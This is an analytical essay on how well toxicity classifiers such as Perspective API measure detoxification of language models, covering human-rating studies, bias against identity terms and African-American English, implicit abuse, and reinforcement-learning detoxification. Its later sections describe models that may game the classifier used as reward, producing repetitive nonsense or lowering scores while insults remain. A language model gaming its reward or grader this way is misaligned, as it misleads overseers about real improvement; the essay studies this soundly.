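Most of the scores were lower for longer samples, even though a longer text has more room for insults. The biggest changes were in the models trained on filtered text. For the strictest filter, Probability of Toxicity on non-toxic prompts was 0.17 with short samples and 0.04 with long ones. The filter lowered measured toxicity by 61 percent on short samples and by 89 percent on long ones.

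Cut-off words probably explain part of this difference. They can cause the classifier to flag any model's output, so they account for a larger share of flags when a model writes little toxic text. If so, the short format made the filter look less effective than it was. But the two formats differ in other ways, and Welbl and colleagues did not measure how many flags came from cut-off words.

DeepMind's researchers used the longer format for the human study. Agreement between raters and Perspective API tended to rise with length, and on toxic prompts it was low for continuations of fewer than 50 words.

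### What the raters judged

After about an hour of training, 49 contractors from Google's internal labelling service rated 300 texts from each of the eight models. At least three people rated each text. They saw the prompt and the continuation, and chose from "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" and "not sure". The instructions followed those used to label Perspective API's training data, with some changes for machine-written text.

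The main change was that raters judged only what the continuation added, taking the prompt into account. The instructions use the example "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses." If the model wrote only the last three words, raters should still call them toxic, because they complete an insult. RealToxicityPrompts scores the continuation by itself, and no classifier could recognize the insult from "in nice houses" alone. Human raters could therefore catch some toxicity that the automatic test misses by design.

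Welbl and colleagues dropped the "not sure" answers, about 1 percent of the total. They counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, then averaged the answers for each text. A text that one rater in three called toxic received 0.33.

The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.49 for the unmodified model and 0.48 overall. Raters therefore disagreed about half as much as they would have by answering at random. Earlier studies of toxicity found similar levels of agreement. The instructions did not specify how to rate sarcasm, neutral reports of violence, quotations of toxic remarks or rudeness towards hateful groups. One continuation, about a man killed by a motorbike, received three ratings of "not toxic", two of "not sure" and two of "toxic".

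### Oversampling and reweighting

A random sample would have contained almost no high-scoring texts. If all prompts were alike, a Probability of Toxicity of 0.01 would mean that the classifier flags roughly one in 2,500 individual continuations, so a random sample of 300 would usually contain none.

Welbl and colleagues therefore generated 100 continuations for each prompt and sorted them into four bands by the Perspective score of prompt and continuation together. For a sample of 300, they drew 105 texts (35 percent) from scores below 0.25, 105 from 0.25 to 0.5, 45 (15 percent) from 0.5 to 0.75 and 45 from 0.75 upwards. They limited scores of 0.5 and above to 30 percent of the sample to spare the raters. Many raters still said that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

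To estimate a model's overall toxicity, they then weighted the ratings to undo the oversampling. Suppose, for illustration, that 98 percent of a model's continuations fall in the lowest band and 0.1 percent in the highest. Each of the 105 low-scoring texts then represents about 0.93 percent of the model's output, and each of the 45 high-scoring texts about 0.002 percent. If raters call all 45 high-scoring texts non-toxic, the estimated toxicity is only 0.1 percentage points lower than if they call them all toxic. A single low-scoring text that all its raters call toxic raises the estimate by 0.93 points.

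In the study, classifier scores and human ratings could agree closely on average yet disagree strongly at the top of the scale because the averages depend almost entirely on texts with low scores.

### The size of the two falls

As the average Perspective score fell across the eight models, the average human rating fell too, in nearly the same order. Welbl and colleagues plot the averages without listing their values. The chart's axes are marked from 0.06 to 0.16 for the classifier and from 0.05 to 0.35 for the raters. If the points span those ranges, the classifier's average fell by about 0.1, or roughly 60 percent, and the raters' average fell by about 0.3, or roughly 85 percent. On this rough reading, the gain measured by the raters was at least as large as the gain measured by the classifier. Welbl and colleagues wrote on DeepMind's website that human judgements "largely matched" the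 classifier's improvement.

The chart's classifier axis shows the average score of a text, while Probability of Toxicity depends on the worst of 25 continuations. Human raters did not score 25 continuations of each prompt, so the headline fall in Probability of Toxicity from 0.44 to 0.01 cannot be checked against human ratings.

The study reports average human toxicity ratings as numbers only for a smaller test, in which the prompts were tweets from two groups of users. This test compared the unmodified model with the one trained on the most strictly filtered corpus, using 100 texts for each model and group. Averaged over the two groups, the human rating fell 71 percent, from 0.105 to 0.03. Probability of Toxicity fell 73 percent and Expected Maximum Toxicity fell 41 percent.

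The first two percentages may match by chance. If the published standard errors are independent, the human-rated fall of 7.5 percentage points could plausibly have been anything from about 1 to 14 points. Based on the test, people probably saw a real improvement, but its size is very uncertain.

A follow-up study by Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, allows a closer comparison and gives a less favourable answer. They detoxified models of 126 million to 530 billion parameters. In their main method, a model generates text and then trains on the half that Perspective API scores as less toxic. They also used DExperts, which steers one model with two others, and trained those two on text that Perspective API had sorted. They also used Perspective API to measure the toxicity of the results.

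For the human study, DeepMind took 300 prompts and had each of 19 models write 25 continuations of each prompt. Five people rated the continuation in each set of 25 that had the highest Perspective API score. Across the 19 models, the average human rating and the average Perspective score had a correlation of 0.97.

The average Perspective score nevertheless fell more than the average human rating. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, combining both methods lowered the Perspective average from 0.57 to 0.27 and the human average from 0.44 to 0.25. The human-rated gain of 0.19 was a little under two thirds of the apparent gain of 0.30. In relative terms, the Perspective average fell by 53 percent and the human average by 43 percent. A correlation of 0.97 means that the 19 points lie close to a straight line, but the human rating can still change by only 0.6 for each change of 1.0 in the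 classifier score.

Some of this gap may come from how Wang and colleagues chose the texts. From each set of 25, they used the one that Perspective API scored as most toxic, which favours texts whose toxicity it overestimates. The average Perspective score exceeded the average human score by 0.13 for the unmodified model but by only 0.02 for the most detoxified one, so part of the apparent gain was a reduction in these overestimates. Welbl and colleagues reweighted their sample to represent ordinary output, which may be one reason their chart suggests the opposite result.

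### False alarms among the highest scores

Welbl and colleagues looked separately at continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75. The classifier's average score for these texts stayed around 0.85 in every model, as expected given the cutoff, but the human raters' average fell towards zero as the detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of the texts that the classifier still scored as likely to be toxic were false positives.

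Some of these errors are hard to explain from the text. A description of a Belgian-style ale served in a cold glass scored 0.90, and an advertisement for lessons on the double bass and the bassoon scored 0.95. The false positives also mentioned identity groups disproportionately often.

A rising share of false alarms does not require the classifier to get worse. Let p be the share of toxic texts in a model's output, s the classifier's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is then

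s p / [s p + f (1 − p)]

If a classifier flags 80 percent of toxic texts and 1 percent of non-toxic ones, 90 percent of its flags are correct when one text in ten is toxic. That share falls to 45 percent when one in a hundred is toxic and to 7 percent when one in a thousand is, because toxic texts become rarer while the classifier's error rates stay the same.

False alarms make the improvement look smaller if they remain after detoxification, as in the earlier example of a filtered corpus, and larger if they disappear. The flagged share of output from DeepMind's most detoxified models was far below 1 percent, so these models must also have produced fewer of the harmless texts that Perspective API wrongly flags. Filtering the corpus would be expected to cause this, since it removes harmless documents with raised scores along with toxic ones. The apparent gain then includes the loss of some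 harmless text, which raters would not count as an improvement.

Machine-written text also differs from the Wikipedia and news-site comments that Perspective API was trained on. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, a later DeepMind paper that several of the same researchers worked on, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) doubt that the API's scores mean much for generated text that differs greatly from those comments in length, topic or style. They suggest that one word might raise the score of a long passage in which it does no harm. They also show how context changes a judgement with the example "They should all be killed", which sounds like a threat until the preceding sentence shows that it refers to faulty experiments.

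### Whether the classifier itself became less accurate

The study also reports the Spearman correlation between the human ratings and the classifier's scores, which measures how closely the two agree on the order of the texts. This is useful because the share of false alarms cannot show whether detoxification made the classifier less accurate.

| Model | Perspective API and raters | BERT and raters |
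|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Corpus filtered at 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Corpus filtered at 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Corpus filtered at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output rejection | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Filtered at 0.05, with rejection | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three methods | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Results from the two stricter corpus filters fit the theory that a classifier used in training loses accuracy on the models it has shaped. Both used Perspective API, whose correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.49 to about 0.30, while BERT's fell only from 0.59 to between 0.52 and 0.54. The theory does not fit the results from output rejection, which used BERT to select texts, because BERT's correlation rose slightly and Perspective API's fell. When Welbl and colleagues combined all three methods, both correlations returned to roughly their original level.

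With 300 texts per model, a correlation can shift by 0.05 or 0.1 by chance, and each model's sample contained a different mix of scores. The table therefore suggests some loss of accuracy after filtering, but it doesn't establish that overlap between the training and grading classifiers caused it. BERT agreed with the raters better than Perspective API did on seven of the eight models, even though both were trained on Jigsaw-style labels. Welbl and colleagues do not say how much measured toxicity would have fallen with BERT as the grader.

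The researchers also calculated correlations between classifier scores and human ratings within each score band, for the unmodified model and the most strictly filtered one. For texts scoring above 0.75 on toxic prompts, the correlation fell from 0.65 in the unmodified model to 0.13 in the filtered one. On non-toxic prompts it fell from −0.11 to −0.33, so higher scores in that band did not correspond to higher human ratings even before detoxification. Low correlations are expected within a narrow band because the scores hardly differ. The top band also contained few texts, with only three for the model that used all three methods. If half of such texts were really toxic, a sample of three would contain no toxic texts one time in eight.

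### How much missed toxicity the study could detect

The analysis of texts scoring above 0.75 can reveal only false positives, because false negatives have low scores. Evidence about false negatives has to come from the lower bands, and the study included about 105 texts per model that scored below 0.25.

Those texts dominate the weighted average. If a detoxified model had replaced open insults with many that Perspective API scored as harmless, raters would have found some of them in the lowest band and the human average would have stayed high. Instead, the human average fell along with the classifier's, which is good evidence that detoxification did not merely replace most of the toxicity with forms the classifier could not detect.

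Smaller amounts could have gone unnoticed. Even if raters had found nothing toxic among 105 low-scoring texts, the true rate in that band could have been almost 3 percent. Perspective API flagged far less in the most detoxified models, about 0.04 percent of continuations on non-toxic prompts by the earlier arithmetic. The classifier could therefore have missed many times as much toxicity as it flagged without any of the missed toxicity appearing in the sample. Welbl and colleagues do not break the human averages down by band for each model, so the study gives no estimate of the classifier's sensitivity before and after detoxification.

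The rating instructions also limited which of the classifier's misses the study could detect. Raters applied nearly the same definition of toxicity that Jigsaw had given to the people who labelled its training comments, so both the raters and the classifier would overlook harms outside that definition.

A model can also score well by writing nonsense. Raters judged whether each text was comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with its prompt, and the detoxified models differed from the unmodified one by at most 4 percentage points on each measure. For PPLM, however, Welbl and colleagues removed highly repetitive outputs before the raters saw them, so the ratings don't measure how often steering produced such text. The strictest corpus filter more clearly weakened the model, which predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters.

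The study also tested fairly mild optimization. Its rejection method chose among at most four continuations, and none of its methods used reinforcement learning to reward the model for better scores. Its reassuring result about missed toxicity may not hold for a model trained for thousands of steps, which could learn to produce texts that the classifier scores too favourably.

### What later papers take from the study

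Welbl and colleagues write in their abstract that human raters "often disagree with high automatic toxicity scores" after strong interventions. They mean that the raters found less toxicity in those texts than the classifier did, not that people still saw toxicity in models that the classifier had passed. The finding supports their claim that Perspective API had become a poor guide to further improvement. Because Probability of Toxicity was already 0.00 for text written without a prompt, they doubted that lowering the metric further would make the models any less toxic to human readers.

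Hartmann and colleagues cite the study as an example of filtering training data with Perspective API. They argue that the tool's errors go undetected when it is also used to score the model. The study's human ratings did reveal false positives, because raters could disagree when the classifier flagged a text as toxic. The argument applies better to false negatives, for which the study's only evidence is limited and comes from its low-scoring texts. Hartmann and colleagues do not measure the size of the effect either.

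Wang and colleagues cite the study to justify measuring toxicity with Perspective API, saying it found Perspective scores to be strongly correlated with human evaluation. The correlation was strong for the averages of whole models, but for single texts it ranged from 0.17 to 0.59. *Get more for less* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, cites other studies to say that Perspective API is well correlated with human judgements, and cites Welbl and colleagues for the classifier's potential biases.

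## Identity terms, dialect and implicit abuse: errors that pass from classifier to model

Toxicity classifiers make more errors on some kinds of text than on others. They often flag harmless text that is about minority groups or written in African-American English, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and they often miss abuse that contains no abusive words.

Developers who detoxify a model with such a classifier can pass both errors on to the model. If the classifier flags harmless text, filtering removes that text from the corpus, and steering or rewards make the model less likely to write similar harmless text. Abuse that the classifier misses stays in the corpus, gets through output filters and receives a high reward.

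Both errors can make the apparent gain larger than the gain that human raters find, because the score counts the loss of harmless text as an improvement and leaves out abuse that the classifier misses.

### How a harmless word raises the score

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced one cause of over-flagging to a classifier's training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions of the classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments.

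In the test sample, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, the probability that a comment containing "gay" was toxic was 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58 percent. The same calculation gives about 48 percent for "queer", 19 percent for "Muslim", 12 percent for "white" and 6 percent for "heterosexual". A classifier can therefore reduce its training error by raising the score of any comment containing "gay". It needs many harmless examples to learn when the word is harmless, and the collection had few of them.

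Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages to the training data from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, about different groups. The probability that the classifier scored a toxic sentence above a harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960, and accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the imbalance in the training data was a cause of the error.

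However, more examples do not correct mistaken labels. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, note that crowd workers are often unfamiliar with African-American English and misjudge it as toxic. A classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will make the same mistake.

Over-flagging persisted in Perspective API. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test sentences and had five people check each label. They used Perspective's identity-attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, instead of its general toxicity score. The classifier correctly passed 84 percent of neutral sentences that named a group, but only 54 percent of positive ones. It passed 28 percent of sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, and 16 to 18 percent of sentences that denounced hate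 speech. It passed only 4 percent of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die". A language model trained to avoid a high score could therefore learn to avoid objecting to hatred, although *HateCheck* tested only classifiers.

### What detoxification removes along with the abuse

In DeepMind's study, Welbl and colleagues looked for identity terms in the texts that Perspective API scored above 0.5. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 percent of these texts from the unmodified model and in 30.2 percent of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered corpus. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9 to 11.7 percent.

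Filtering removed much of the openly toxic text, so texts that mention gay people or Muslims made up a larger share of what the classifier still flagged. This larger share does not mean that the filtered model wrote about these groups more often. In the unmodified model, 0.7 percent of all continuations contained "gay", so a continuation with the word was about 6 times as likely as the average one to score above 0.5. If the word became no more common after filtering, that ratio rose to at least 43.

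One of the researchers read 50 of these continuations and judged 32 percent harmless, 34 percent toxic and 34 percent unclear. By this rough check, false positives made up between about a third and two thirds of the texts, depending on how many of the unclear ones were harmless. A developer who kept lowering the model's toxicity score further would remove many harmless mentions of gay people.

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the filtered models predict text about different groups. They used the loss, which is −ln of the probability a model gives each token of a text, averaged over the tokens. When the loss rises by 0.1, the geometric mean of these probabilities falls by about 10 percent. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on web documents that Perspective API scored below 0.1. As intended, it made the model much worse at predicting toxic text, raising the loss by 0.9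 on documents scored at 0.5 or above.

Filtering can worsen a model's predictions of harmless text about some groups more than others, creating a disadvantage that the original model did not have. The unmodified model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among four American ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it.

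Filtering also widened an existing gap in the model's loss between dialects. Welbl and colleagues compared tweets in African-American English with tweets in White-aligned English, sorting them by a statistical estimate of the writer's demographic group. The unmodified model's loss was 5.53 on the African-American English tweets and 4.77 on the others, probably because only 0.07 percent of documents in its training corpus are in African-American English. Perspective API gave 27.9 percent of the African-American English tweets a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of the others. Nobody rated these tweets by hand, so it is unclear how much of the difference in scores is error.

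Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied four other detoxification methods to GPT-2: further training on harmless comments, PPLM, output filtering, and GeDi, which uses a smaller language model to shift next-token probabilities. All four relied on labels from Civil Comments. PPLM multiplied perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups.

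Stronger detoxification widened the disparity between dialects. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest tested setting, the ratio was almost 400. The tweets were paired versions of the same messages in the two dialects, so a difference in subject matter does not explain the result.

Xu and colleagues used Perspective API to remove toxic tweets from their test data. This probably also removed harmless tweets that the classifier wrongly flags as toxic, the ones detoxification is most likely to affect. The test may therefore understate the damage from detoxification.

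Crowd workers also compared continuations from GPT-2 with continuations from its detoxified versions, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They found every detoxified version less toxic, but the text was worse for prompts in African-American English, and the detoxified models often changed the subject. Workers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often with these prompts as with White-aligned ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the general loss of quality may come from training on comments and testing on tweets.

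### Toxicity scores for two dialects

Perspective API can also score a model's output in one dialect as more toxic than readers would. These are the results by dialect from the small human test in which Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model and measure | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, Probability of Toxicity | 0.72 | 0.59 |
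| Strictest filter, Probability of Toxicity | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Unmodified, average human rating | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Strictest filter, average human rating | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

Filtering reduced Perspective's toxicity scores in both dialects, but scores for African-American English prompts went from 22 percent to 57 percent higher than those for the other dialect. Human raters' average toxicity scores after filtering were slightly lower for African-American English. Welbl and colleagues conclude that toxicity was similar in the two dialects and that automatic scores alone are not enough.

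The human ratings are too imprecise to show which dialect has the higher toxicity. If the standard errors are independent, the difference of −0.02 has a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.04²), or 0.05, so the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.12 and 0.08.

The human average also describes single continuations, whereas the classifier's result is based on the worst of 25. If all prompts were alike, the classifier would have flagged about 1.0 percent of single continuations for African-American English and 0.6 percent for White-aligned English. People rated only 100 texts for each dialect, and they would need to rate thousands to detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points.

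The raters may also have shared some of the classifier's bias. Welbl and colleagues did not use race and dialect priming, which draws raters' attention to a writer's likely background or dialect to reduce racial bias in their labels. The comparison gives a good reason to distrust the gap measured with Perspective API but does not establish that the gap is false.

### Bias that loss measures can miss

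Loss can reveal bias in a model trained on filtered text, but it may not reveal severe bias in an output filter. The filter may block almost everything a model writes about a group while the average loss on text about that group hardly rises. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a simple filter that keeps sampling texts from a model until it accepts one.

Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes text x. The filter accepts the text with probability c(x), which is 1 if the classifier considers the text harmless and ε if it does not. The small number ε is the minimum acceptance rate, without which the filter might never finish. The filtered model then writes x with probability

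p′(x) = p(x) c(x) / Z

where Z is the share of all texts that the filter accepts. Because c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, p′(x) is at least ε p(x). Taking −ln of both sides and dividing by the number of tokens n gives the bound:

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

The filter reduces the probability of a rejected text once, but the loss spreads that reduction over all its tokens. For texts of different lengths, the largest possible increases are:

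| Minimum acceptance rate ε | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.046 | 0.009 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.037 |

If a classifier flagged every text that mentions a female actor, and the filter accepted only one in 100 million of them, the model would almost never produce such a text. Yet its loss on a 100-token text about a female actor would rise by at most 0.18 per token. For comparison, Welbl and colleagues' unmodified models with 1.4 billion and 417 million parameters differ by 0.25 in their loss on ordinary web text.

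They also calculated upper limits on the increase in loss for an actual filter with a very strict threshold and an ε of 1 in 100 million. The limit was 0.30 for sentences about female actors and Hispanic Americans, 0.27 for male actors, and 0.21 for European Americans and Asian Americans. If we assume 25 tokens per sentence, every rejected sentence would add 0.74 to its own loss. An average increase of 0.30 would then mean that the filter rejected about 41 percent of the sentences, and an increase of 0.21 about 28 percent. A difference of only 0.09 in loss could therefore reflect a 12-point difference in the percentage of sentences rejected.

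A large difference in loss is evidence of bias, but a model can be biased even when the difference is small. Welbl and colleagues extend this caution to corpus filtering, because a model trained on a filtered corpus learns to produce text that an output filter would accept. Xu and colleagues left output filtering out of their perplexity comparison because it acts only after the model has made its predictions, so they had to rely on readers to see its effects.

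### Abuse without abusive words

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) explain in *ToxiGen* that a classifier which relies on mentions of minorities, without considering what a sentence means, will both flag harmless statements and miss subtle hate. They give "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong" as an example of a harmless statement that such classifiers flag. Implicit abuse, such as a demeaning stereotype in polite language, contains few of the words that classifiers learn to associate with toxicity.

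Collections of labelled comments often lack examples of implicit abuse because researchers tend to find toxic text by searching for keywords. Hartvigsen and colleagues therefore used GPT-3 to produce 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half are toxic and half harmless, and 98.2 percent of them contain no profanity or slurs. Further training on these statements improved existing classifiers by 7 to 19 percent on three collections of implicit abuse written by people. The classifiers had evidently missed some of this abuse because their training data lacked suitable examples.

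Estimates of how much implicit abuse Perspective API misses vary widely. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, it flagged 85 percent of implicitly derogatory sentences and 96 to 99 percent of explicitly derogatory ones. But these sentences all named the group they insulted, which gave the classifier a strong cue.

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested Perspective API on SASS, their set of 250 short examples. It flagged only about 9 of the about 181 examples that people had judged toxic, a sensitivity of 5 percent. It also flagged all 18 examples that used swearwords harmlessly. GPT-3, after seeing a few labelled examples, recognized 52 percent of the toxic ones.

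SASS shows that Perspective API has large blind spots, but the 5 percent figure does not estimate how often the classifier misses abuse in ordinary text. In each toxic category, Piedras and colleagues selected 15 of the 25 examples because the classifier scored them below 0.5, and wrote the other 10 using what they had learned from the first 15. They also supplied the human ratings. On 1,000 tweets from an existing test of hate speech, Perspective API had an F1 score of 0.48 and GPT-3 had 0.52, a much smaller difference than on SASS.

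*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including Perspective API, using about five million queries. All five missed implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, though the services from OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better. The services also over-flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. Replacing one commercial classifier with another is therefore unlikely to remove either kind of error.

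### Whether missed abuse passes into the model

If a classifier misses implicit abuse more often than open abuse, filtering text with it raises the implicit share of the abuse that remains. Suppose 1,000 continuations include 60 openly abusive texts, of which the classifier flags 95 percent, and 40 implicitly abusive ones, of which it flags 20 percent. Rejecting the flagged texts leaves 3 openly abusive texts and 32 implicitly abusive ones. The number of abusive texts falls by 65 percent, but the share that is implicit rises from 40 to 91 percent.

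No one seems to have tested this prediction by having people count implicit abuse in a model's output before and after detoxification with a classifier. The closest experiment is by Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*. They had a language model rewrite a collection of hate speech in milder terms and chose among the rewritten versions partly by their scores from Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. They then trained GPT-2 XL and three other models on the chosen versions and tested these models with ToxiGen's statements as prompts.

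For GPT-2 XL, Probability of Toxicity fell by 67 percent, from 0.54 to 0.18, on the kinds of abuse the rewriting covered. On abuse about disabilities, which the rewriting had not covered, it fell by 53 percent, from 0.40 to 0.19. The method therefore helped less with unfamiliar subjects.

However, Detoxify also scored the output. Hartmann and colleagues note in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Detoxify was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it may well miss the same implicit abuse. A low score could mean that the models stopped writing such abuse or that Detoxify failed to recognize it. The detoxified GPT-2 XL also wrote more repetitive text, with less than half as many distinct three-word sequences for its length. Without human toxicity ratings, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

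*DetoxLLM* (2024) tested models on a different task, rewriting toxic statements from ToxiGen. One of the two classifiers that scored the rewrites was more suitable because it had been trained on ToxiGen's examples of implicit abuse. The models scored better than an earlier rewriting system, but these scores do not show how often a detoxified model would produce an implicit insult when it is not given one to rewrite.

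The claim that abuse missed by the classifier passes to the model is therefore an inference. The inference is strong for output filtering, which by definition lets through any abuse that the classifier rates as harmless. It is weaker for corpus filtering, which removes whole documents and so will also remove some implicit abuse if implicit and open abuse often appear in the same documents.

The fall in DeepMind's human toxicity ratings is some indirect evidence against a large effect, because Welbl and colleagues told the raters to mark discriminatory language and stereotypes about groups as well as profanity. But the raters did not record implicit abuse separately, so its share of the remaining toxicity could have grown even as the total fell.

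## Reinforcement learning with the same classifier as reward and grader

Reinforcement learning optimizes a classifier's score more directly than corpus filtering does, because every update aims to improve the score of text the model has just written. Three studies used Perspective API scores both as the reward and to report their results. Of these, only the study that introduced Quark also had people judge the toxicity of the output. They found that toxicity had really fallen, but their judgements cannot confirm by how much.

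### The training loop

In each round of training, the language model writes continuations for a batch of prompts, and the classifier scores them. The training program turns each score into a reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. It then adjusts the weights so that continuations with higher rewards than expected become more probable, and the next round starts from the updated model.

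In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, each text x is worth

reward(x) − β log(p(x) / p₀(x))

where p₀ is the original model's probability for the text, p is the current model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made a text 20 times more probable, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, so a text with a reward of 0.9 is worth only 0.6. Averaged over the model's texts, the penalty is β times the KL divergence.

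The penalty mainly protects fluency. When Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) removed it in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, their model repeated nontoxic fragments such as "prec prec prec".

Quark also works in rounds. After training on all five groups of scored texts, the model writes new texts using the best group's token. The program adds these to the pool, sorts it again, and continues training. Lu and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty hardly changed the toxicity scores or the fluency, perhaps because the model was still learning from all five groups.

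Training only on the best group had a much larger effect. Probability of Toxicity fell from 0.035 to 0.014 on the validation prompts, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the number of distinct two-word sequences, relative to length, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Perspective API therefore gave its best score to a version whose text was less fluent and more repetitive. Lu and colleagues detected this only because they also measured fluency and diversity.

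### Perspective API as reward and result

Quark's reward was 1 minus Perspective's toxicity score. Lu and colleagues trained the large version of GPT-2 and tested it on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations of each. Expected Maximum Toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.196, and Probability of Toxicity fell from 0.520 to 0.035. On prompts from a collection of creative writing, Probability of Toxicity fell from 0.610 to 0.018, so the apparent gain extended beyond the kind of prompt used in training.

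Wu and colleagues also started from the large GPT-2 and used PPO to compare their whole-output and sentence rewards. If Perspective scores the text at 0.1 after one sentence, 0.6 after two and 0.5 after three, the sentence reward is −0.5 for the second sentence and 0.1 for the third. If the second sentence contains an insult, the third can get its reward by lowering the score of the whole text, even though the insult remains. The whole-output reward also gives the model an incentive to lower the score this way.

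The test took the highest Perspective score among four continuations of up to 48 tokens and averaged it over prompts and three training runs. This average fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the whole-output reward and to 0.081 with the sentence reward. These figures are much lower than Quark's partly because the test takes the highest score among 4 continuations instead of 25. Nobody rated the detoxified texts by hand, since the paper's human evaluation covers a different task, long-form question answering.

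*Beyond Sparse Rewards* combines Perspective's score with a reward from a second language model, the critic. The critic, GPT-3.5 in the main experiment, marks the toxic passages in each output, and the tokens in those passages are rewarded separately. The total reward adds 0.5 times the critic's reward to 1 minus the Perspective score. Training on 85,000 prompts reduced Expected Maximum Toxicity on 10,000 non-toxic test prompts from 0.527 to 0.133, and Probability of Toxicity from 52 to 0.7 percent.

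Training on the critic's reward alone improved Perspective's score more than training on Perspective's reward alone, which gives some reason to think that the fall did not come only from fitting Perspective's errors. The critic, GPT-3.5, probably does not make all the same mistakes as Perspective API, so part of the improvement should be real. This evidence is weaker than a fully separate reward would provide, because the critic can receive Perspective's score before it marks a text.

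In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, people rated only the summaries from another experiment. If all prompts were alike, a Probability of Toxicity of 0.7 percent would mean that Perspective flags about one continuation in 3,500. People would have to read many thousands of texts to check that rate. Grading with a separate classifier would have taken less work, and the paper does this in its sentiment experiment, where the reward and grading classifiers were trained on different collections of film reviews.

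### What people found in Quark's output

Lu and colleagues compared Quark with six alternatives on 100 random test prompts, for a total of 1,200 comparisons. Three crowd workers judged which continuation in each pair was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The alternatives included PPO with the same Perspective reward and domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which trains GPT-2 further on the 2 percent of web documents that Perspective API scores as least toxic.

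The table gives the results for RealToxicityPrompts. Quark's own Probability of Toxicity was 0.035.

| Compared with | Its Probability of Toxicity | Quark rated less toxic | Alternative rated less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 21% | 7% |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 20% | 8% |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 12% | 12% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 14% | 10% |
| PPO | 0.044 | 12% | 12% |

Raters clearly preferred Quark to the original GPT-2, but they judged single continuations, while Probability of Toxicity depends on the most toxic of 25. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, Perspective API would flag about 2.9 percent of GPT-2's continuations and 0.14 percent of Quark's, a difference of less than 3 percentage points. The raters' margin was 14 points, so most of their preferences must have concerned texts that Perspective scored below 0.5. They confirmed that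 Quark's ordinary output was milder, but they saw too few of the most toxic texts to check the fall in Probability of Toxicity from 0.520 to 0.035.

Lu and colleagues write that people rated Quark less toxic than every alternative, although the comparisons with DAPT and PPO were ties. The tie with PPO is unsurprising because Perspective also scored PPO and Quark almost equally. The tie with DAPT is more surprising because DAPT had achieved only a third of Quark's improvement over GPT-2 in Probability of Toxicity.

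This pattern would appear if Quark had learned to exploit Perspective's errors more than DAPT had. DAPT uses the classifier only to choose documents, while Quark optimizes the score of its own output. Chance could also explain the pattern, since each row has at most 200 comparisons. With so few, a tie is compatible with a true margin of about 7 points in either direction. On the creative-writing prompts, raters preferred Quark to DAPT by 16 to 10 percent.

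### Preference pairs chosen by the grader

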